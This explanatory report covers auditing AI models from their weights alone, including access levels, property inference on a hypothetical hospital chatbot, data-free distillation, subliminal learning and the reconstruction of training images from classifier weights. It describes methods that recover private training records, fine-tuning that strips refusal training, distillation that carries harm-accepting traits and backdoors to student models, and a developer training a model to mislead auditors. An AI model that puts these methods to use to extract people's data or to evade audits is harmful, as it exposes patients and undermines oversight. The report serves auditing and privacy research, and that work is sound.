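# What auditors can learn from model weights alone without training data

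## What does an auditor hold when it has the weights but not the data?

A modern AI model consists of an architecture, which is a fixed plan of calculations, and weights, which are the very large set of numbers those calculations use. To train the model, the developer runs it on examples, often billions of them, and keeps adjusting the weights to improve the outputs. The trained model works without the examples, so the developer can hand over the weights and keep the data secret. Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model, but its developer usually doesn't release the training data. *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (2026) names Pythia, OLMo and SmolLM as model families that publish both weights and training data. DeepSeek-R1 and Llama 3 are more typical. Their weights are public, but outsiders can only guess at the data used in the last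 stage of their training, as Morris, Yin and colleagues noted in *Approximating Language Model Training Data from Weights* (2025).

An auditor, meaning an outsider who checks a model against a law, a standard or the developer's own claims, may therefore get the weights and little else. Suppose a hospital downloads an open-weight language model, trains it further on messages between its doctors and patients, and releases the resulting chatbot as weights only. The health regulator wants to know whether the chatbot will ever recommend a dangerous dose, and whether it takes chest pain less seriously when the patient is a woman. The regulator also wants to know whether the hospital used messages from its HIV clinic, which it had promised to leave out, whether one particular patient's message is in the training data, and whether a stranger could extract that message.

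The hospital has reason to keep the messages private because they are medical records. Commercial developers have other reasons. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (2026) attributes their growing secrecy about data and architecture to competition. Copyright is another reason. Lawyers dispute whether training on copyrighted works is fair use (Casper, Ezell et al., *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, 2024), and a developer that publishes its dataset shows rights holders which works they could sue over. Sometimes the law protects the secrecy. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (Cen and Alur, 2024) cites California's consumer privacy statute, which requires risk assessments from some businesses but does not oblige them to reveal trade secrets.

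### From data to weights

A neural network passes its input through layers of simple processing units, and each weight is the strength of one connection between units, as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* explains. To train the network, the developer measures its error on an example and computes the gradient: the direction and size of the change in each weight that would most increase that error. Training then moves every weight a small step the opposite way:

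new weights = old weights − η × gradient

Here η (eta) is a small number that fixes the size of the step.

A toy model with a single weight *w* illustrates the arithmetic. The model multiplies its input by *w*, which starts at 1. The first training example pairs the input 2 with the correct output 6, but the model outputs 2. The squared error is (2 − 6)² = 16 and the gradient is 2 × (2 − 6) × 2 = −16, so a learning rate of η = 0.05 moves the weight from 1 to 1.8. The model now outputs 3.6 for the same input, which is closer to 6.

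Now try to run this backwards. An auditor who sees only the 1.8 learns next to nothing about the example. One who also knows the starting weight and the step size can work out that the gradient was −16. But an example pairing the input 1 with the output 9 would have given −16 as well, and so would 4 with 6. And this was one step. A real training run adds up an enormous number of them:

final weights = starting weights − η × (g₁ + g₂ + … + gₙ)

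Each gradient g in that sum depends on the weights at that training step, which the auditor has not seen. The auditor can still learn something about the data, because a real model has billions of weights and the toy model has only one. Each weight supplies an equation, and together these equations can rule out many datasets.

Language models are trained in stages. Pre-training on billions or trillions of examples takes weeks or months and produces a base model. Fine-tuning continues the training on a smaller, chosen dataset, such as the hospital's messages. The *Glossary* of the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) lists pre-trained weights, fine-tuned weights and weights saved partway through training as different types. The two stages also differ in how much of their data the weights could hold. Morris and colleagues put a model with a trillion weights at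 about 2 terabytes on disk, while the data for fine-tuning may take up less than 1 gigabyte. Such a model may be too small to store all its pre-training text, but it has ample room for the hospital's messages, although this doesn't show that it stored them.

### What the weights allow

With its own copy, the regulator can run the chatbot as often as its computers allow. It can see the probability the model gives to each possible next word and skip any filters the hospital has put around the public version.

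An auditor can also read the activations, the intermediate numbers that each layer produces between input and output. Casper and colleagues give the example of a model that might flatter its users' political views. An auditor could train a simple classifier to predict from the activations whether a user is conservative or liberal. If the classifier fails, that is evidence that the model does not tailor its answers to the user's politics, and better evidence than sample chats would provide, though a better classifier might still succeed. The regulator could run the same check for the patient's sex in questions about chest pain.

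Gradients are also useful after training. An auditor can compute the gradient with respect to the input instead of the weights to find, for example, which change to a question would most increase the chance that the model answers with a fatal dose. This works directly on images, because pixel values vary smoothly. Text is made of separate units, so researchers studying language models need approximations or a guided search through possible wordings.

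Finally, the regulator can fine-tune a copy of the model. Developers train models to refuse harmful requests, but fine-tuning on a few new examples can undo most of that training. The regulator can therefore use fine-tuning to look for abilities that ordinary questioning does not bring out.

How much an auditor gains from access to a model's internals depends on what the audit is testing. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) simulated audits by training small neural networks to act as the auditor, varying their size, their access to the model's internals and the number of queries they could make. ("Data" in the title means queries to the model, not its training data.) More queries and a larger auditing network helped more than internal access in estimating the gap between a classifier's average predictions for two groups. Internal access was decisive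 in catching a developer who passes off the model's response to some other input as the real one. Access to one hidden layer made most of the difference in detecting lies told by four large language models. The fairness test used small classifiers with five inputs, so its exact trade-offs may not carry over to a chatbot. Still, on the chest-pain question, the regulator may gain more from thousands of extra test questions than from the activations.

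### Levels of access

Casper and colleagues sort access into four kinds:

- **Black-box access** lets the auditor send inputs and read outputs, and no more.
- **Grey-box access** adds some internal information, such as activations or output probabilities.
- **White-box access** covers the whole model: weights, activations, gradients and the freedom to fine-tune.
- **Outside-the-box access** covers what surrounds the model, including documentation, source code, the developer's own test results and the training data.

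Under this scheme, an auditor can have complete white-box access without seeing any training examples. Anyone who downloads the hospital's chatbot is in that position. Casper and colleagues also describe "de facto" white-box access to a model that its developer keeps private, in which the auditor can run any computation on the model but cannot copy the weights.

Other papers define the access levels differently. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) keeps the first three levels but puts training data in a separate category, "model information". *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) also excludes custom fine-tuning from white-box access. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) includes training data in white-box access and takes a company investigating its own system as the standard case.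 An auditor whose contract promises "white-box access" should check which definition the developer means.

For some purposes the weights are more useful than the data. Cen and Alur observe that one dataset can lead to many different models, depending on the architecture and training settings, so the data alone cannot determine how a particular model behaves. They compare black-box testing to crash-testing a car, and access to the weights to crash-testing it and also inspecting every component. But even a full inspection does not reveal the developer's process and reasoning, so the regulator cannot learn from the weights whether the patients consented.

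### Behaviour, properties and records

The questions about doses and chest pain concern the model's behaviour, and the regulator could answer them equally well with a second model that behaved the same way. The question about the HIV clinic concerns a property of the dataset, such as its topics, proportions or size. The question about one patient's message concerns an individual record.

In its catalogue of attacks on machine learning, NIST (2025), the US standards institute, also distinguishes data reconstruction, which recovers the content of a record, from membership inference, which establishes only that the record was in the training data. Membership inference can still do harm. If a dataset covers patients with a rare disease, knowing that someone's record is in it reveals that person's diagnosis. NIST also distinguishes reconstruction from model inversion, which searches for inputs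 that a model associates strongly with a given output. Inversion might produce a typical face for a name, but it does not return an actual training photograph.

One experiment on properties comes close to the hospital's case. In *Can We Infer Confidential Properties of Training Data from LLMs?*, Huang, Yadav and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned three open language models on sets of 6,500 patient–doctor conversations in which 30, 50 or 70 per cent of the patients were women. They then gave each model a patient's opening line, had it generate thousands of texts, and measured the share of female patients in them. When the models were fine-tuned on whole conversations, this estimate was off by less than 6 percentage points on average for every model and every share. When they were fine-tuned only on the doctors' replies, the average error reached 47 points in the worst case, probably because the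 models kept the base models' tendency to write about women 63 to 68 per cent of the time.

A more elaborate method cut the average error in the harder setting by 40 to 50 per cent, also without examining the model's internals. The researchers trained dozens of comparison models on data with known shares of women and learned which word frequencies went with which share. This required them to know the base model, the fine-tuning procedure and the size of the dataset, and to have their own set of similar conversations.

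A developer can also distort such a count by training the model further. In *Alignment Defends LLMs from Property Inference Attacks*, Huang, Yadav and colleagues (2026) used further training to shift fine-tuned models' outputs towards a share chosen in advance, without changing the original dataset. This made two output-based estimates, the simple count and the word-frequency method, less accurate. If the regulator samples the chatbot and finds few mentions of HIV, the hospital may have trained it to produce that result.

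### What else the auditor may hold

Few published methods use only the weights. The most common additional input is the base model, because many open-weight releases are fine-tuned versions of other open-weight models. Subtracting the base model's weights from the fine-tuned model's leaves only the changes from fine-tuning. In the toy example, having the base model is like knowing that *w* started at 1.

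An auditor can search a large public corpus, such as a collection of web pages, for documents that resemble the training data. Candidate texts are documents that the auditor already holds and suspects were in the training data. For example, a patient who complains to the regulator might bring her own messages. To test them properly, the regulator also needs matched controls, texts of the same kind that it knows were not in the training data, such as messages from the same months to a hospital that shared nothing with the developer. The controls help the regulator tell whether the chatbot predicts the patient's message well because it was trained on it or only because the message is ordinary.

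| Method | What it aims to recover | What the auditor needs besides the weights |
|---|---|---|
| Data-free distillation (training a second model to imitate the first on made-up inputs) | Behaviour | No data, but a model to train, often one with pre-training behind it |
| Search for undisclosed behaviours | Behaviour | Sometimes nothing; the base model helps |
| Sampling outputs and counting | Properties | Prompts that suit the subject, and a way to label the outputs |
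| Comparison with the base model | Properties, or data with a similar effect | The base model, plus a public corpus or labelled examples |
| Model inversion | Typical inputs for a given output | Usually some knowledge of what a realistic input looks like |
| Reconstruction from a classifier | Records | Knowledge of the range in which the data lie |
| Text extraction | Records | Nothing to produce text; a corpus or candidate texts to confirm where it came from |
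| Membership inference | Presence of a record | Candidate texts and matched controls |

Some methods need information besides the weights, which is easy to overlook. The method of Morris and colleagues approximates fine-tuning data by searching a public corpus, but assumes that the auditor knows the training algorithm and the number of steps. *WARP* (Huang, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) estimates the proportions of different topics in the fine-tuning data from two sets of weights, but requires knowing the possible topics beforehand and having labelled examples of each from the same source. NIST describes a reconstruction method that recovers one training record if the attacker already has all the others.

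*Reconstructing Training Data from Trained Neural Networks* (Haim, Yehudai and colleagues, 2022) comes nearest to using the weights alone. It rebuilds actual training images from the weights of small classifiers. These had only two classes, very small starting weights and at most 1,000 training examples, according to *Reconstructing Training Data from Multiclass Neural Networks* (2023). Even this method draws on outside knowledge about the range of the data, such as the valid range of pixel values. *No Prior, No Leakage* (2025) reports that the reconstructions get worse as the attacker's assumption about that range moves away from the truth.

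Copying a model's behaviour requires the least data. *Data-Free On-Policy Distillation* (Li, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) trained one model to imitate another with no outside examples, using questions the original model generated. However, the imitator was already a capable language model and was closely related to the original.

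## Can the model's behaviour be copied without any data?

Distillation trains one model, the student, to imitate another, the teacher. Both models receive the same input, and training adjusts the student's weights to bring its output closer to the teacher's. Nobody needs to know the correct answer, because the teacher's output is used as the target. That output also contains more information than the correct answer alone. If an image classifier gives a photograph a 90 per cent chance of showing a cat and a 10 per cent chance of showing a dog, the student learns that this cat looks slightly like a dog.

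The usual measure of the difference between two such outputs is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

KL(teacher ‖ student) = Σ p × log(p / q)

Here p is the teacher's probability for an answer, q is the student's probability for the same answer, and the sum runs over all possible answers. If the student gives cat and dog 50 per cent each, the divergence is 0.9 × log(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 × log(0.1/0.5), or about 0.37. It is zero only when the two outputs are identical.

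Distillation normally uses the teacher's own training data or similar real examples. Data-free distillation has to make up its inputs, and random noise is a poor substitute. In *Data-Free Learning of Student Networks* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2019), a student distilled on noise read 88.0 per cent of handwritten digits correctly, compared with 98.9 per cent for a student distilled on the real training images.

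### Making up images

An early method, described in *Data-Free Knowledge Distillation for Deep Neural Networks* (Lopes, Fenu and Starner, 2017), adjusted noise images until they produced activations like those of the real training images. The best student model trained on these images read 92.5 per cent of handwritten digits correctly. However, the method requires a record of the real activations, which the developer has to save and release with the model. Chen and colleagues pointed out that most models come without one.

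Chen and colleagues copied a model, the teacher, without any of its training data. They trained a generator, a network that turns random numbers into images, and used the teacher to score the images. The generator scored well if the teacher assigned each image to one class with high confidence, if the images produced strong activations inside the teacher, and if all the classes came up equally often. A student model trained on these images classified 98.2 per cent of handwritten digits correctly, and 92.2 per cent of images in CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes.

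Yin, Molchanov and colleagues (2019) noticed in *Dreaming to Distill* that many image models contain a record of their training activations. These models use batch normalization, which rescales the activations in a layer by their mean and variance. During training, the model keeps running averages of both, which summarise how the training images activated each layer. The model needs these averages to run after training, so they are stored in the same file as the weights.

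Their method, DeepInversion, is a form of model inversion. It starts from noise, picks a class such as "cat", and changes the pixels step by step to reduce this total:

classification error + roughness penalty + α × Σ (‖mean − stored mean‖ + ‖variance − stored variance‖)

The classification error falls as the teacher becomes more confident that the image shows a cat. The roughness penalty discourages jagged pixel patterns that are rare in photographs. The sum compares the activations of the made-up images with the stored averages, layer by layer, and α sets the weight of this comparison.

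Yin and colleagues added these terms one at a time on CIFAR-10, with a teacher that scored 95.4 per cent. With the classification error alone, the student scored 13.6 per cent, barely better than guessing. Adding the roughness penalty raised this to 30.0 per cent, and adding the stored averages raised it to 91.4. A final term, which favoured images on which teacher and student disagreed, raised it to 93.3. On ImageNet, a much harder set with 1,000 classes, a student trained on 140,000 made-up images scored 73.8 per cent, compared with 77.3 for its teacher.

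Most of the improvement therefore came from the stored averages. The images kept the features needed for classification and simplified the rest. For example, a bear's head was detailed, but grass became plain green.

This is possible without the weights. Mukherjee, Pulikunnel and colleagues (2026), in *ZOPGA-KD*, estimated the gradient from outputs alone by nudging an image in random directions and recording how the teacher's confidence changed. They report results comparable to white-box methods, though each nudge requires a query. Shao, Zhang and Wang (2023), in *Conditional Pseudo-Supervised Contrast for Data-Free Knowledge Distillation*, note that data-free students still perform worse than their teachers, whereas students trained on real data sometimes outperform theirs.

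### Letting the teacher write the questions

Most language models do not use batch normalization, so they store no such averages, but they can write their own inputs. Li and colleagues gave each teacher a short instruction to create a new problem, for example a challenging maths problem about geometry, and supplied no examples. They made 1,024 requests per teacher, sampled four outputs for each, and removed duplicates and badly formatted text. They did not check that the questions made sense, and one question describes an impossible network with 12 points, 30 links and no loops of three or four links.

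The student then answers the questions. At every token (a word or part of a word) in its answer, the teacher supplies its own probabilities for what should come next, and training moves the student towards them. Researchers call this "on-policy" distillation because the student learns from text it wrote itself. The objective to minimise is:

L = average over questions and answers of Σₜ KL(student ‖ teacher)

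The sum runs over the tokens t of the answer. The student now comes first in the KL divergence, so its probabilities determine how much each possible token counts. In the cat-and-dog example, this reversed divergence is about 0.51, because the student gives 50 per cent probability to an answer that the teacher gives only 10 per cent. Li and colleagues included only the student's most likely tokens at each position to save computation.

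Li and colleagues tested three arrangements. In the first, the student was a DeepSeek model with 1.5 billion weights, and the teacher was the same model after further training by reinforcement learning. In the second, both were Alibaba's Qwen3 models, but the teacher had 30 billion weights and the student 1.7 billion. The third used three further-trained versions of the student as teachers, one each for mathematics, code and following instructions. The scores below are averages over benchmarks (standard sets of test questions). The starting scores in the first two rows are calculated from the gains that Li and colleagues report.

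| Teacher | Student's starting score | Trained on real questions | Trained on self-generated questions | Trained on empty prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Further-trained version of the student | about 47 | 56.41 (about 17,000 questions) | 56.61 (64 questions) | 56.00 |
| Larger model from the same family | about 34.5 | 47.36 (about 17,000 questions) | 49.16 (64 questions) | 35.44 |
| Three specialists | 24.21 | 31.18 (7,458 questions) | 31.31 (1,000 questions) | 26.07 |

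With a single teacher, 64 made-up questions worked as well as about 17,000 real ones. For the three specialists, Li and colleagues also calculated how much of the original gap between student and teachers had closed. The teachers averaged 31.42, each in its own field, so 1,000 self-generated questions recovered

(31.31 − 24.21) / (31.42 − 24.21) = 98.5%

of the gap. The real questions recovered 96.6 per cent, and just eight self-generated ones recovered 75.6 per cent. Every score is the best that a run reached at any point when tested on these same benchmarks, so all of them are probably a little flattering.

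A small number of questions is enough partly because the student answers each one many times, and each answer leads to different corrections. By Li and colleagues' measure, 4,096 answers to a single question covered about half of the corrections that a large set of other questions produced. The subject of the questions also mattered less than one might expect. Students trained on programming problems, with the mathematical ones removed, still made 96 and 92 per cent of the gains in mathematics that came from training on maths problems. The students seem to have learned a general way of reasoning more than particular facts.

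Li and colleagues then replaced the questions with an empty message. The DeepSeek student kept 95.6 per cent of the gain it made with real questions, but the Qwen3 student kept only 7.4 per cent. The empty message worked for the student that already tended to make up its own questions. When they sampled replies to empty messages before training, the DeepSeek student made up a problem and tried to solve it 62 per cent of the time, while the Qwen3 student did this once in 1,024 attempts.

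### What a copy is worth to an auditor

The regulator can already run the hospital's chatbot, so it does not need a copy to find out what the chatbot tells patients. A smaller copy would take less compute to query, and one with a simpler structure might be easier to understand. *Does Knowledge Distillation Really Work?* (Stanton, Izmailov and colleagues, 2021) mentions work that distils large models into simpler ones to gain insight into medical diagnosis. The ability to copy a model without data probably matters more to developers, since keeping the data secret does not stop someone with the weights from copying much of what the model can do.

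However, Li and colleagues worked under favourable conditions, because every student was closely related to its teacher. Less closely matched pairs can do worse. *When Do We Need On-Policy Distillation?* (2026) reports that standard on-policy distillation falls behind a simpler variant when teacher and student overlap little at the start. In one comparison in *Demystifying On-Policy Distillation* (2026), the best-performing teacher was the least effective at teaching. A regulator would do best to start from the hospital's base model, if that model is available.

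The instructions also named the subject, maths. When Li and colleagues left out the narrower topic, such as geometry, scores changed by between −0.60 and +1.50 points, but the instructions still asked for a maths problem and the benchmarks tested maths. A regulator who doesn't know that the hospital used messages from its HIV clinic has no particular reason to ask for questions about HIV drugs.

Rare behaviour is easy to miss for the same reason. Suppose the chatbot recommends a fatal dose in reply to one question in 10,000. If the 64 self-generated questions were a random sample of what patients ask, the chance of including such a question would be about 0.6 per cent, rising to about 10 per cent with 1,000 questions. The student could match the teacher's average score even if its training examples never included the fault.

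### Equal scores and equal answers

Two models can get the same benchmark score without one being a perfect copy of the other. If each answers 80 out of 100 questions correctly, they may have only 60 correct answers in common, with one right and the other wrong on the remaining 40. Stanton and colleagues observe that a student that does better than its teacher has also failed to copy it exactly. After training on 1,000 self-generated questions, Li and colleagues' student scored 23.85 in mathematics and its maths teacher scored 23.02, although chance could explain so small a difference.

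A more direct test is top-1 agreement, the share of inputs for which teacher and student give the same top answer. Stanton and colleagues distilled a small digit-reading network into another with the same architecture and got more than 99 per cent agreement. Agreement was far lower for a larger network trained on photographs in 100 classes, although the student again had the teacher's architecture and could in principle have matched it perfectly. More inputs helped only modestly. One reason was that training never found the matching weights, so the student disagreed with the teacher even on the inputs it had trained on. *Revisiting Knowledge Distillation* (2025) also found that agreement always fell short of 100 per cent. For language models, *On the Generalization vs Fidelity Paradox in Knowledge Distillation* (2025) found only a weak link between how often a student agreed with its teacher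 and how well it performed.

Even perfect agreement on the training inputs doesn't guarantee that a student will copy the model's behaviour. In *Rethinking Knowledge Distillation for Diffusion Language Models*, Sun, Xu and colleagues (2026) studied models that write by filling in blanks over several steps. They proved that a student can match its target exactly on every partly blanked text used in training and still generate text almost entirely unlike the real data. In their proof, the student fills several blanks independently, so a student that has learned "chest pain" and "sore throat" might write "chest throat". On-policy distillation reduces this problem by training on the student's own output, where the teacher can correct such combinations.

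Distilled students inherit some of their teachers' errors. *How Far Can Foundation Models Be Distilled for Efficient Jet Tagging?* (2026) studied models that classify particle collisions and found that, in all 30 pairs, the distilled student repeated more of the teacher's mistakes than the same student trained without a teacher. A student's mistake is therefore a reason to test the teacher on the same input.

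An auditor who measures agreement also needs to know how consistent the teacher's own choices are, because chatbots choose their words partly at random. *Staged Semantic Distillation* (2026) replayed each of an AI agent's recorded decisions 20 times, and gave rare and common actions equal weight. The agent repeated its original choice about 94 per cent of the time when it received its earlier analysis, but only about 79 per cent when it had to redo the analysis. A student that agreed with the recorded choices 75 per cent of the time would be almost as consistent with them as the teacher was when it redid the analysis.

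The regulator should test the hospital's original chatbot, rather than a copy, to answer the question about chest pain. *Repairing the Trustworthiness of Distilled Language Models* (2026) cites earlier findings that distillation can change a model's social biases in ways that ordinary performance scores don't show. A copy might treat women's symptoms more or less seriously than the original does, even if its medical answers are equally good on average.

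### Do hidden traits pass to the student?

A student model can pick up some of its teacher's traits from training data that seems unrelated to them. Alex Cloud and colleagues discovered this effect in 2025 and named it subliminal learning. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes a version in which the experimenters tell the teacher that it loves cats and ask it to continue lists of random numbers. They discard every reply that contains anything but numbers and separators, and fine-tune the student on the rest. The student then answers "cat" more often than before when asked for its favourite animal.

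Cloud and colleagues attributed this to teacher and student starting with the same weights. When they do, under certain conditions, a small training step towards the teacher's outputs on any subject also moves the student's weights towards the teacher's, so the student acquires the trait as well. Consistent with this, *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) describes the effect as most reliable when teacher and student derive from the same model.

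Researchers disagree about how robust subliminal learning is. Nief and colleagues attribute it to LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that saves computing resources by freezing the original weights and training a small add-on. In their experiments, the effect disappeared when they fine-tuned all the weights. It also depended on the wording around the question. One student named the wolf in about 50 per cent of its replies when the chat began with the same hidden instructions as in training, but in only 13 per cent without them. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) found no transfer through numbers between the OLMo and Qwen model families in either direction.

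In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) found transfer after full fine-tuning, and between models with different starting weights, data and architectures, but its strength varied greatly. When teacher and student came from the same small Pythia model, 97 per cent of students came to favour the chosen animal more than any student in a control group did, typically by 35 percentage points. Between the Pythia and OLMo architectures, 14 per cent did, typically by 2.5 points. Most of these experiments used very small models, and the strongest transfer between different Pythia models often came after training so long that it harmed the student's general language ability.

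Tang and colleagues' results for on-policy distillation matter more here, because Li and colleagues used that method. The student wrote the text, and Tang and colleagues removed any passage that mentioned the teacher's preferred animal. The teacher supplied only probabilities. Even so, a preference for bears passed to the student in 26 of 30 pairings of different models. Much of the signal was fairly direct, because the teacher gave the word "bear" a raised probability in places where the student hadn't written it. When Tang and colleagues left animal names out of the calculation, transfer fell sharply.

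More serious traits can pass in the same way. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) found that misaligned behaviour transferred even when the teacher only scored text written by the student. In *Imprinting*, Tang and Yen (2026) trained two versions of a Qwen3 model, one more willing than the other to risk harming people to reach a goal. Both then taught three smaller students, an older Qwen model and two models from other families, using correct answers to ordinary science questions. In tests afterwards, the Qwen student avoided the harmful option 31 per cent of the time after learning from the harm-accepting teacher and 59 per cent after learning from the harm-avoiding one. When the teachers only scored the student's own answers, the gap narrowed to 28 against 36 per cent. The effect was weaker with teachers made from a Mistral model, and one student showed hardly any.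 Tang and Yen also cite evidence that distillation can preserve backdoors, which are behaviours an attacker plants in a teacher to appear only on a certain trigger.

If the student lacks a suspected trait, the teacher may still have it, because the trait may have failed to transfer. If the student shows the trait, the auditor needs a second student, taught by a model without the trait, to rule out that the first student had it from the start.

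The strength of a trait in the teacher also doesn't determine how much of it reaches the student. Tang and colleagues taught the teacher its bear preference through fine-tuning documents and varied how those documents expressed it. Moving the statements about bears from the end of each document to the beginning left the teacher's preference about as strong, but the student picked up much less of it. Writing the statements in the first person strengthened the teacher's preference but reduced the transfer. Two teachers can therefore give the same answers about bears and still produce different students because of how their fine-tuning documents were written, and an auditor with only the weights has never seen those documents.

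## Can training examples be rebuilt from a classifier's weights?

A student model copies its teacher's behaviour but gives the auditor none of the teacher's training records. Researchers have tried to recover training records mostly from image classifiers, because small classifiers are simple enough to analyse mathematically and a recovered image is easy to compare with a real one. Suppose the hospital also releases a classifier that sorts photographs of moles into "cancer" and "harmless", and the regulator wants to know whether a stranger could recover a patient's photograph from its weights.

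### Typical images

Model inversion is the older approach. In 2015 Matt Fredrikson and colleagues applied it to a face-recognition model with one class per person. Their method is a simpler forerunner of DeepInversion, and adjusts the pixels of an image x only to minimise

classification error of f(x) for class y

where f is the classifier and y is the chosen person.

Inversion produces a typical face, not a training photograph. The face can resemble the person because every training image in that class shows the same person. If the members of a class look different, the result may not resemble any of them. Haim and colleagues inverted a small classifier that separated animals from vehicles and got blurry images, probably averages of each class. Inverting the mole classifier would produce a generic cancerous mole at best.

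A classifier's high confidence in an image doesn't guarantee that the image is recognisable. *SoK* (Wen, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reviews and benchmarks ten reconstruction methods. The images it produced with Fredrikson's method look like random noise, but a separate classifier still assigned them to the intended classes with more than 90 per cent confidence.

Later methods get realistic images by searching through the outputs of an image generator, a network G that turns a list of random numbers z into an image. The auditor trains the generator on public images of the same kind, then looks for the z that minimises

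classification error of f(G(z)) for class y

A generator trained on public photographs of faces will nearly always produce a convincing face, whether or not the classifier's weights contain the details in it. Suppose a classifier recognises one patient only by his beard and jaw. The generator still has to add eyes, hair and a background, and it will use ones that are common in the public photographs. The result will look like a photograph of the patient, but the eyes may be nothing like his.

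Wen and colleagues tested how much of the detail came from the generators rather than the classifier by training the generators on a different collection of faces. The results got only moderately worse, which suggests that some of the detail came from the classifier. In another test, they trained a classifier on photographs, some of which had a black square in one corner. DeepInversion reproduced the square without using any outside images, so the square must have come from the classifier.

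Reconstructed images can become more realistic without becoming more accurate. Wen and colleagues applied Revealer, a generator-based method, to classifiers trained on 1,000 to 20,000 celebrity photographs. With more training photographs, the generated faces as a group became more like the real ones. For each of 1,000 individual photographs, the researchers then asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, which classifier's reconstruction was closest. GPT-4o chose the classifier trained on 1,000 photographs in 349 cases and the one trained on 20,000 in 54.

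Inversion can still help an auditor who doesn't know what a classifier is for. *An Automated, Scalable Machine Learning Model Inversion Assessment Pipeline* (Shumaker, Carpenter and colleagues, 2025) describes a test for military image classifiers. The test inverts each class using a generator, then uses a model that can describe images in words to suggest what the class contains. Ten images per class worked about as well as 100. However, the researchers scored the system by having it choose from the true class names, which a real auditor may not have.

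### An equation for the training images

Haim and colleagues set out to recover actual training images. Their method depends on what happens when training continues after a classifier gets every training example right.

Give each mole photograph x a label y, which is +1 for cancer and −1 for harmless. The classifier's output is Φ(θ; x), where θ stands for all the weights, and its sign is the classifier's answer. The product yΦ is therefore positive when the answer is correct, and it grows as the classifier becomes more confident. The usual measure of error for such a classifier is

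log(1 + e^(−yΦ))

This never quite reaches zero, so training keeps pushing yΦ up. The push from one example is proportional to

1 / (1 + e^(yΦ)) × y × ∇Φ(θ; x)

Here ∇Φ is the gradient of the output with respect to the weights, the direction of weight change that raises the output fastest. The fraction in front shrinks quickly as confidence grows. It is about 0.12 for an example with yΦ = 2 and about 0.000045 for one with yΦ = 10, so the first example changes the weights more than 2,000 times as much, other things being equal.

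Late in training, nearly all the change in the weights therefore comes from the examples closest to the boundary between the two classes. Mathematicians say that these examples lie on the margin. Their contributions keep accumulating until they dwarf the starting weights, and the weights approach, apart from their overall scale, a point where

θ = Σ λᵢ yᵢ ∇Φ(θ; xᵢ)

The number λᵢ is the coefficient of example i. It is never negative, and it is zero for every example off the margin.

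That is only the intuition. Two earlier papers, by Lyu and Li and by Ji and Telgarsky, proved the result for networks in which multiplying all the weights by a constant multiplies the output by a fixed power of that constant. The proof assumes infinitely small training steps and unlimited training time. Under these conditions the weights approach, apart from their overall scale, a stationary point of this problem:

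minimise ½‖θ‖² subject to yᵢΦ(θ; xᵢ) ≥ 1 for every training example

The problem is to find the smallest weights that still classify every example correctly by some margin. A stationary point meets a standard set of conditions for a solution, and the weighted sum above is one of them. Weights that meet these conditions may not be the smallest possible, even among similar weights, but the reconstruction method needs only the weighted sum.

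An auditor with the weights knows θ and can calculate ∇Φ for any image. The unknowns are the images and their coefficients. Haim and colleagues start with candidate images made of noise, label half of them +1 and half −1, and adjust the candidates and coefficients together to minimise

‖θ − Σ λᵢ yᵢ ∇Φ(θ; xᵢ)‖² + penalty for negative λ + penalty for impossible pixel values

The auditor needs only an upper limit on the size of the training set, because the search uses at least twice as many candidates as there are training images. Extra candidates can end up with coefficients near zero or as duplicates of other candidates.

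Haim and colleagues first tried this on 20 points arranged in a circle. Starting from 100 random candidates, the search recovered all 20 points with a little noise, while ordinary model inversion found seven.

Each weight supplies one equation for rebuilding the training images, and each image adds one unknown per pixel value, plus one for its coefficient. A small colour photograph from CIFAR-10 has 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 values. The main network that Haim and colleagues used has two hidden layers of 1,000 units, which gives it about 4.07 million weights for such photographs, enough equations for about 1,300 images. With more images than that, the unknowns outnumber the equations and recovery is impossible in general, as Shen, Wang and colleagues (2026) note in *Data Reconstruction*.

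### How many images come back

Haim and colleagues trained one classifier on 500 CIFAR-10 photographs to separate animals from vehicles, and another on 500 handwritten digits to separate odd from even. Each network went through its training set a million times. The photograph classifier was right on 77.6 per cent of new images, and the digit classifier on 88.0 per cent. The researchers then ran the search 100 times, with different settings and 1,000 candidates each time. Dozens of the resulting 100,000 images closely resembled real training images but were slightly noisy.

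In *Deconstructing Data Reconstruction*, Buzaglo, Haim and colleagues (2023) counted a reconstruction as good if it scored at least 0.4 on a similarity scale where 1 means identical. A two-class network trained on 500 photographs yielded 40 good reconstructions, or 8 per cent of the training set. A ten-class network trained on the same number yielded 101, probably because having more classes creates more boundaries and so puts more examples on the margin. The ten-class network was also much less useful, classifying only 32 per cent of new photographs correctly.

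These counts overstate what an auditor could achieve. To find the successes, the researchers compared the candidates with the real training images, which an auditor does not have. Wen and colleagues argue that an evaluation should not allow this, because it uses information an attacker would lack. An auditor would have 100,000 images, most of them useless, and no reliable way to tell which few dozen matched real training images. The coefficients offer some help. In the circle experiment, Haim and colleagues removed near-duplicates and candidates with small coefficients, which left a clean set.

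The original method also worked best when the first layer started with unusually small weights. Buzaglo and colleagues removed this restriction for networks trained with weight decay, a common technique that adds a penalty for large weights to the training error:

total error = Σ error on each example + (c/2) × ‖θ‖²

The constant c sets the strength of the penalty. When training settles, the gradient of this total is close to zero, so the penalty's gradient, cθ, nearly cancels the gradient from the examples. Dividing by c shows that θ is again approximately a weighted sum of gradients at the training examples. This argument doesn't require unlimited training time or a particular measure of error. Buzaglo and colleagues used it to recover images from networks trained to predict numbers and from a small convolutional network. Convolutional networks are designed for images, and the original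 method had failed on them. Examples that were hard to fit were the easiest to recover.

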